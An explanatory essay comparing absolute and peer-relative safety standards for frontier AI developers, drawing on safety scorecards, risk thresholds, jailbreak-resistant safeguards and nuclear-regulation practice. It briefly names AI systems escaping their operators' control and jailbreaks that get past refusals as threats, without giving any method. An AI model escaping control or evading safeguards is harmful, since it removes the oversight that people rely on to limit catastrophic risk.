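# How safe is safe enough for advanced AI: judging developers by the risk of what they build or by comparison with their peers

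## Two ways of asking whether an AI system is safe enough

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accept that these systems could do serious harm. A system might help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer networks, or escape its operators' control. Each company takes precautions, and there are two ways to judge whether they are enough. A peer-relative standard compares a developer with other developers, while an absolute standard sets an acceptable level of risk that applies whatever other developers do.

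A company can meet one of these standards and fail the other, because the developer that runs the least risk in its industry may still run more than is acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first, with a C+ overall and a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns threats to humanity's survival. Its rank shows only how it compares with the other eight companies. The D+ suggests that the reviewers also had some fixed idea of adequacy in mind, though a letter grade does not show how much risk they would accept.

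Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of those reviewers, asked for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reproduces his statement, which adds that company heads admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. Ranking the companies against one another would not reveal the gap between those risks and the level Russell asked for.

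### The basic terms

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Safeguards reduce the risk through measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring what users and models do, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management separates the inherent risk, before any safeguards, from the residual risk, which remains once they are in place. Whether a system is safe enough depends on its residual risk.

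*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models of 2023, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline matters a good deal because the same model can add a lot of risk to a world without AI and almost none to a world where a rival has already released something similar.

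Real estimates show how these terms relate. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The study's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median answers of 46 experts. Their baseline was 0.3% a year. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and at 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

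Without the protections, the absolute risk is 1.25% and the marginal risk is 0.95 percentage points. With them, the marginal risk falls to 0.1 points. The marginal figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and an AI company controls only part of the protection. Still, the correct answer to "how much risk?" depends on whether one means absolute or marginal risk, and on whether the protections are in place.

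They also show why an absolute standard need not be a limit on total risk. If a regulator capped the total chance of such an epidemic at 0.01% a year, the existing risk would exceed the cap even without any contribution from AI. A sensible cap therefore applies to the risk that AI adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. This standard is still absolute if the baseline is fixed. If the baseline is whatever competitors have released, the permitted risk changes with their releases, and the standard is peer-relative.

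### Three developers and one limit

In a hypothetical case, three developers each run a system that could cause a catastrophe of some agreed size. The table shows each system's yearly chance of causing one even with all safeguards working. Society has decided to accept no more than 0.01% a year from any one developer.

| Developer | Residual risk per year | Place among the three | Residual risk as a multiple of the limit |
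|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1st | 10 |
| B | 0.5% | 2nd | 50 |
| C | 2% | 3rd | 200 |

Developer A is five times as safe as B and twenty times as safe as C, so a customer, employee or investor choosing among the three would have good reason to prefer it. But A is still ten times over the limit, however risky B and C are. If C became ten times worse, A would look even better by comparison, though its own risk would not have changed.

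The absolute standard has its own difficulty, because the limit has to come from outside the comparison. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI. The 0.01% in the example is an assumption, and anyone who seriously proposes such a number has to justify it.

### Why one limit demands more of a more capable model

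Leave the number where it is and let the models improve. To a first approximation,

residual risk = risk without safeguards × share of that risk that the safeguards fail to stop.

Safeguards may let through at most L ÷ U of the risk, where L is the limit and U is the risk without safeguards. Suppose a model would carry a 1% yearly risk without safeguards, and the limit is 0.01%. Its safeguards may then fail at most once in 100 times. Under the same limit, a more capable successor with a 10% risk without safeguards would need safeguards that fail at most once in 1,000 times, or one-tenth as often.

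Engineers who design shutdown systems for chemical plants reason in the same way. They estimate the risk of a hazard without the protective device, compare it with a tolerable level, and use the gap to work out how reliable the device must be. The same calculation can be applied to the biosecurity forecasts. By the experts' medians, the protections leave about a tenth of the added risk. To reduce that added risk from 0.95 percentage points to below 0.01, they could leave only about 1/95 of it.

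A peer-relative standard does not require developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models become riskier. Suppose all three developers move to models with ten times the unprotected risk and keep the same safeguards. Each developer's residual risk rises tenfold, with A's going from 0.1% to 1%, but the ranking stays the same, so a reviewer who looked only at the ranking would miss the increase.

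In the formula, the share that gets through is a share of the risk, not of dangerous requests. A filter that blocks 99 requests in 100 may reduce the risk by much less than a factor of 100, because if its failures are independent, someone who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore have testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, use the result to estimate the risk before and after safeguards, and compare the risk the model adds with a threshold. They present this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

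### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Few AI companies set their limits in terms of risk. Companies use safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes predefined thresholds as essential to all such frameworks. These thresholds mark the point at which a model warrants closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that, in practice, companies write the thresholds as levels of capability and promise to add protection, or to stall further development, when a model reaches them. Such promises are known as if-then commitments.

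A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, because harm is what people care about, and capability thresholds as easier to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release.

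A company starts with the risk it will accept, works out how a model could lead to the harm in question, estimates how the danger changes with the model's abilities, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the limit is 0.01% a year, the harm is an engineered epidemic, and 100 people without training make a serious attempt to cause one each year. The model may then add at most one in a million to each attempt's chance of success.

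Nobody can directly measure a risk of one in a million. Suppose experts divide the work into five laboratory steps and judge that a model able to guide a novice through three of them adds a risk of one in ten million per attempt, or 0.001% a year across all 100 attempts. They judge that a model able to guide a novice through all five adds one in 10,000 per attempt, or 1% a year. The capability threshold then belongs between three and five steps, and a prudent company would set it nearer to three because tests can miss abilities that users later find. The model that can guide a novice through all five steps is the 1% model from the previous section, and its safeguards may fail at most once in 100.

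This approach appeals to companies because they can test before release whether a model guides novices through laboratory steps, but not how many people will attempt mass murder next year. Even forecasts of capabilities, arguably the easier half of the problem, can be badly wrong. Most participants in the biosecurity forecasting study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

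Capability thresholds are convenient but can miss changes in risk. In the invented example, if the number of attempts rises from 100 a year to 1,000, the risk rises tenfold while the model's capability, and so the threshold, stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues criticize current practice on these grounds, saying that thresholds written in terms of capability often neglect the threat landscape and other outside circumstances. They add that companies often leave out the safety margin that would allow for flawed tests and for safeguards that attackers get around.

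A worse failure is to set a capability threshold without deriving it from a stated risk tolerance. The threshold still implies some tolerance for risk, but nobody outside the company can tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company's framework referred to bringing risk to an "acceptable" level without defining the word, and each capability threshold served as an implicit tolerance. The reviewers wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Pistillo cites a threshold in OpenAI's 2023 framework that depended on "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently.

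Replacing the words with numbers is harder for AI than for older technologies. Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris said it was difficult to set precise limits on the probability of a catastrophic failure like those used in aviation, according to the OECD article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (which shares its main title with Koessler and colleagues' paper).

### Why people compare developers at all

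There are good reasons to compare developers with their peers, even if doing so can look like avoiding the real question. The most obvious is that absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. For example, an evaluator who gives two models the same dangerous requests can learn which one refuses more often without knowing how likely either is to contribute to a catastrophe.

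Comparison also rewards improvement. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index to put reputational pressure on companies whose commercial incentives may work against safety. A strict limit gives developers little reward for improving when they are all far above it. If Developer C cut its risk from 2% to 0.5%, it would have removed fifteen times as much risk as A has, and it would still fail the limit. A ranking would at least show that C had caught up with B.

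The most serious reason is that the public is exposed to every developer at once. If the three risks in the example are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 2.6%. Eliminating A's risk entirely would lower that to about 2.5%, while making C as careful as A would lower it to about 0.7%. Someone who cares about the total therefore has good reason to ask how the developers differ and how to bring the worst of them up to the level of the best.

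The absolute standard can also increase total risk if only one developer keeps it. Suppose A concludes that it cannot get its risk below 0.01% and shuts down, and its customers move to C, whose risk rises from 2% to 2.2% as more people use its system. The total is now about 2.7%, higher than when A was breaking the limit. If C's risk rose by less than about 0.1 percentage points, A's departure would leave the world safer, and safer still if C took the departure as a warning and slowed down. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to carry on is therefore making an empirical claim about what those rivals would do in its absence.

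## Scorecards that compare AI companies with one another

Several outside groups now grade AI developers on safety and publish the results. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they did not apply it to any company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, draws on that rubric and scores twelve companies on what their frameworks promise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which looks more widely at what companies do and gets most of the press attention.

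### How the AI Safety Index works

For the fourth edition (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators measure model behavior, such as results on safety benchmarks. Many more concern the company, such as whether it lets outsiders test a model before release or protects whistleblowers. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, outside research and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

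Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the domains closest to their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score. It used the American grading scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
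| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

OpenAI received a C, 0.02 points short of a C+, though one passage in the institute's report lists its grade as a C+.

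The reviewers had instructions not to grade on a curve. Their grading sheets used "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", so in principle all nine companies could have passed, or all nine could have failed. But the reviewers judged the companies' practices, so the grades still don't measure risk against an absolute standard.

The institute also let each reviewer decide how much each indicator should count. One could give most weight to outside testing and another to whistleblower protection. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The reviewers make recommendations, but a company with a C+ cannot work out exactly what would earn it a B.

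### Twelve frameworks and a 54% ceiling

The SaferAI researchers were more explicit about how they scored companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

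Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers call this score the "peer ceiling".

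The figure gives companies some reason for optimism, since a company can hardly call a commitment impossible when a competitor has made it. But a company that copied its peers perfectly would still miss 46% of the available marks, and it would have no example in the industry of how to earn them. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so a company could lead the industry on that criterion with a mark of 10%.

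The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. The researchers suggest that companies can adopt risk committees and internal audits from banks and nuclear operators, which have long used them, whereas good methods for setting and measuring an acceptable level of AI risk may not exist yet. If so, copying can improve risk analysis and evaluation least, even though this is the weakest part of the frameworks and the part that an absolute standard needs most.

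The peer ceiling also depends on who the peers are. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, while the next-best company scored 25%. If G42 abolished the committee, the ceiling on that criterion would drop to 25%, although the other eleven companies would be no more dangerous than before.

The researchers describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and do not claim that a company scoring 100% would pose an acceptable risk. The 54% measures how much of this demanding checklist the industry's published promises cover when taken together.

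### Ranks, curves and fixed criteria

Readers of a scorecard can easily confuse a rank, a grade on a curve and a grade against fixed criteria. A rank is a company's place among the companies compared. A grade on a curve depends on how well the other companies did, as when a teacher gives the best paper in the class full marks and scales the rest to match. A grade against fixed criteria depends only on the company's own work.

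Meta's result in the SaferAI assessment shows how judging a developer by its risk can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with its peers. The first column below uses the published scores, and the other two use invented changes to those scores.

| Meta's result | As published | If Anthropic and OpenAI each lost ten points | If every company doubled its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among the twelve | 4th | 4th | 4th |
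| Score as a share of the top score (a curve) | 62% | 88% | 62% |
| Score against the fixed criteria | 21% | 21% | 42% |

Only the score against fixed criteria tracks what Meta itself has promised. Grading on a curve would make Meta look much better if the two leaders got worse, even if Meta had changed nothing. And if every company doubled its score, neither the rank nor the curve would show any progress.

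Both scorecards use fixed criteria, so neither judges companies purely by comparison with their peers. But readers can easily reduce them to such a comparison by quoting "first place" and leaving out the C+ or the 34%. The rankings also depend on what the graders assessed. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI assessment, which gives credit for explicit promises, but well behind it in the Index.

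### Good paperwork and rising risk

A fixed criterion can still measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Amazon's 74% for protecting model weights, the highest score of the twelve, reflects nearly three pages of detail on matters such as encryption. Those pages are some evidence of good security, but only an inspection could show whether Amazon's systems match them. A company with excellent security would score badly if it disclosed little about it. Companies also break promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had promised to share such results.

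The Index covers more than documents, but it has a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must take companies' official reports as truthful, and that it cannot assess how much they spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. The Index has better evidence on harms that have already happened. Its reviewers could mark down OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lawsuits over users' suicides, whatever the companies' benchmark results. There is no such record for catastrophes that have not happened, so for the largest risks the reviewers depend heavily on plans, policies and published research.

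A company's models can also become far more dangerous between editions while its grade stays much the same. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026. Between those editions, its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. The institute had kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company's practices over time. That is sensible, but it also means that a company that keeps the same practices can get much the same grade.

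If a risk grows and safeguards still stop the same share of it, more of it gets through, as with the three developers discussed earlier. A reviewer who grades only the safeguards has no reason to change the grade. Reviewers can grade more strictly as the stakes rise, and some may have done so, but readers can't tell from a letter grade how much it reflects the safeguards and how much the reviewer's strictness. The gap between grades and risk could widen quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's claim that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did a year ago.

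### The "Race to the Top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how comparison makes the whole industry safer. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces push its rivals to adopt it. His main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a practice the company was known for, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have told them, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

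This claim comes from an interested party, but some outside evidence supports it. Anthropic hoped that announcing its safety framework would encourage other companies to introduce their own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the framework, which dates from September 2023, as the first of its kind and counts 11 companies that have adopted similar ones since. Within about two years, such frameworks became common among the leading developers. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because governments also got companies to promise frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

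Many more companies adopted a framework than adopted the commitments in the best ones. The twelve frameworks in the SaferAI assessment are the result of this race, and their median score is 18%. The Index shows little general improvement either. Of the eight companies with grades in both December 2025 and July 2026, one improved, three stayed level and four fell. The period was short, and the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, which may explain part of the decline. But if rivals were catching up with the leaders' practices, more than one of them should have improved.

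Even a successful race to the top might not make any developer safe enough. If Developers B and C in the earlier example copied A until they were equally safe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would fall from about 2.6% to 0.3%. That would be a large gain, but each developer would still be ten times over the limit. To get below it, one of them would have to invent safeguards that none of them yet had. A race might encourage that too, since a company that wants to stand out has a reason to invent better safeguards as well as copy them. But the pressure would stop once recruits, customers and journalists were satisfied, which may happen long before the risk is acceptable.

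Amodei also concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the field. Suppose the race makes B and C as careful as A, but also hastens the arrival of models with ten times the unprotected risk. If the safeguards stay the same, each developer's risk becomes 1%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 3% a year, which is higher than before the race began. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy on balance, and adds that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Scorecards cannot settle whether he is right, because they do not measure how much Anthropic speeds up the field.

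The leading company's example can also lower its peers' standards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. One of the Index's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic's example cannot explain all of this, since Google DeepMind and xAI had already loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the Index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built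 a durable replacement.

Amodei originally hoped that AI would be less dangerous with Anthropic in the industry than without it. This is a claim about marginal risk, measured against a world without Anthropic, and it could be true even if the remaining risk were far too high. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a claim about absolute risk that needs separate support. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

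Amodei does not think that setting an example will be enough on its own, and his essay also proposes legislation. Critics doubt that he should design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

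## Nuclear power: numerical limits on the risk of an accident

In Britain and the United States, government regulators, not the companies that run nuclear power stations, set numerical limits on the risk to people living nearby. An operator cannot meet these limits by showing that another plant is run worse.

### Britain's two lines

British regulators divide risks into three bands. A risk of death above an upper limit is unacceptable except in special circumstances. Below a much lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Between the two limits, regulators expect the operator to show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

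The yearly figures below come from *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the handbook that inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use to judge a plant.

| Risk, per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from activities on the site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public, from activities on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
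| Death of any one person, from radiation accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The often-quoted 1 in 10,000 is a limit on one person's chance of dying in a year, not on the chance of an accident. An accident that happened once in 1,000 years could meet it if the most exposed neighbor had less than a one-in-ten chance of dying each time. ONR therefore has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people, counting deaths in Britain over the following century. It also wants bigger accidents to be rarer, as aviation regulators do. Accidents that give a neighbor a trivial dose of radiation may happen up to once a year, but those that give more than 1,000 millisieverts, a dose that can kill, may happen at most once in 10,000 years.

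The lines reflect risks that people already live with. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that unacceptable risks are too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and offshore fishing. Broadly acceptable risks are similar to those of crossing the road or taking a train.

Most of these numbers guide inspectors and do not legally bind operators. An old plant whose risk is above the upper line may keep running if its operator shows that nothing more can be done in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting it down. ONR also warns inspectors not to argue over refinements that bring an estimate just under a target, since a small revision "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

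*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision that ONR issued for consultation, keeps the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million but changes the purpose of the lower one. The 2014 edition calls it a "basic safety objective" and treats it as a benchmark for modern plants. The draft renames it a "regulatory focus level" and says that nobody should view it as a target. It would mark only the point at which inspectors' time is better spent on other work.

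### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The legal duty applies at every level of risk, even below the lower line. Its usual interpretation comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of slides from the Barbados labor department, a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

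The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of mine roadways secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal found for a miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

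Unlike in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the owner has to prove the case against a safety measure, and must sometimes pay for one that costs more than it is worth. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

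The law sets no ratio of cost to benefit above which a safety measure is no longer required. ONR's guidance cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested at a public inquiry that the cost of protecting the public could reach about twice the benefit when the risk is low and about ten times when it is high.

Suppose a new cooling system would halve the yearly chance of an accident that does £10 billion of harm, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected benefit is £500,000 a year, or £20 million over 40 years if we ignore interest. With a factor of ten, the operator must install the system unless it costs more than £200 million. If the accident were already 100 times rarer, halving its chance would be worth only £200,000 over the same period, and with a factor of two the operator could refuse to pay more than £400,000. For the same proportional improvement, the operator of the more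 dangerous plant may have to spend 500 times as much.

ONR ignores whether the operator can afford the measure, so a struggling company gets no discount.

ALARP does involve comparison with peers. Inspectors usually skip the arithmetic and ask whether a plant follows "relevant good practice", which can include an industry's established habits. But the regulator decides which practices are good enough. HSE says that if a few firms adopt a stricter standard, it can enforce that standard across the industry only after evaluating it and recognizing it as good practice. Those firms may even relax to the accepted standard.

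Following good practice also does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. ONR points out that an operator can meet its duty to do everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk. The same could be true of an AI company that had adopted every affordable safeguard.

### America's one-tenth of one percent

In its 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set goals for the risk from a nuclear plant relative to the other risks that people living nearby face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

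The NRC took an American's yearly risk of accidental death to be about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1% of that gives a limit of 1 in 2 million. It took the yearly risk of dying of cancer to be about 2 in 1,000, which gives a limit of 1 in 500,000. The accident limit is 200 times lower than Britain's upper line, but the two are not strictly comparable because the NRC's is for an average neighbor and ONR's is for the person most at risk. The American figures are also goals for the regulator, and a plant that misses one does not automatically violate its license.

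Engineers find it easier to estimate what happens inside a plant than how many neighbors will die, so the NRC also adopted working targets. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people can get away, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. If such a release would give the average neighbor no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying, a plant that just meets the release target also meets the prompt-death goal, because 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 20 is 1 in 2 million. AI companies make a similar substitution when they replace a risk threshold with a capability threshold. The NRC states the risk goal that its targets stand in for, so outsiders can check whether the targets are strict enough.

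The American limit is absolute in that no operator can loosen it by running a plant badly, but it still depends on the background risk of accidental death. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 227,000 accidental deaths in 2022, or nearly 7 for every 10,000 Americans, and drug overdoses were a large part of the total. If the NRC recalculated its goal from that figure, reactors could impose about a third more risk because more people were dying of overdoses. Under the 1986 statement, nuclear power should also be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity, such as coal.

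These goals cover deaths among the plant's neighbors, but an accident can do great harm without killing many of them. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused no prompt deaths, but the accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. The targets also apply to each reactor separately. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, such an accident would happen about once every 25 years on average.

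### Calculating the odds of a rare accident

Engineers estimate the probability of a reactor accident from the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to count, because no one can run a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether it meets its target. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

Engineers first list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they consider whether each safety system that should respond will work. They take the failure rates of valves, pumps and batteries from test and maintenance records and use them to calculate how often a whole system fails. They then multiply the probabilities along each possible sequence of events.

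The table shows a small "event tree" with invented figures. A plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, so both fail one time in 2,500 if their failures are independent. A pump driven by steam from the reactor can then cool the core until power returns, but it fails one time in ten. If the core overheats, the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material one time in ten.

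| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Containment | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | About 1 in 20 |
| Both fail | Works | Not needed | Core safe | About 1 in 56,000 |
| Both fail | Fails | Holds | Core damage, no large release | About 1 in 560,000 |
| Both fail | Fails | Fails | Core damage and large release | 1 in 5 million |

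The two paths that end in core damage have a combined probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. A real assessment repeats the calculation for fires, floods, earthquakes and many kinds of equipment failure, and adds the results. To compare a plant's risk with limits on deaths, engineers must then estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and what dose people would receive.

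The exercise is useful even if the final number is wrong, because it shows which paths contribute most to the risk and therefore where another pump or a better procedure would reduce it most.

### When the safeguards fail together

The figure of 1 in 2,500 for the two diesels is correct only if they fail independently. But the same mechanic may have serviced both, or both may draw on the same contaminated fuel. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, the chance that neither starts rises to about 1 in 430, and the estimated frequency of core damage rises nearly sixfold. A third diesel would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

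At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded diesel generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the separate machines would have thought this almost impossible. In the invented plant, a flood that came once in 1,000 years and disabled everything would by itself cause core damage 500 times as often as the whole event tree predicts, and ten times as often as the American target allows.

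A calculation can also omit a cause because nobody thought of it. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through control cables and disabled several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow. An event tree that covers only whether the pumps start would omit the chance of operators doing this.

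The first large assessment of this kind, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and one reactor's core at Three Mile Island partly melted two months later.

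Regulators have since learned not to rely on the calculation alone. ONR also asks designers to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant can withstand any significant fault with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. It wants several independent barriers between a fault and the public, so that one bad estimate is less likely to lead to disaster.

### Comparing the estimates with the record

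In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated from the worldwide record that there was one core-melt accident for every 3,704 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), nearly three times the rate in the American target. They also found little or no sign, depending on which list of accidents they used, that the industry had become safer by learning from its accidents.

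In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), Suvrat Raju compared the accident frequencies calculated by the industry with the accident record. Raju concluded that the record was enough to reject the calculated frequencies with high confidence, even allowing for changes in safety standards over time and differences between regions.

Both results should be read with some care. There have been so few core melts that adding or removing one changes the estimated rate considerably. The world's reactors also differ. Chernobyl's design had flaws that Western reactors did not share, so its explosion is weak evidence about whether an American engineer calculated an American plant's risk correctly. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the target rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years was about one in three, so Three Mile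 Island alone does not show that American plants miss the target.

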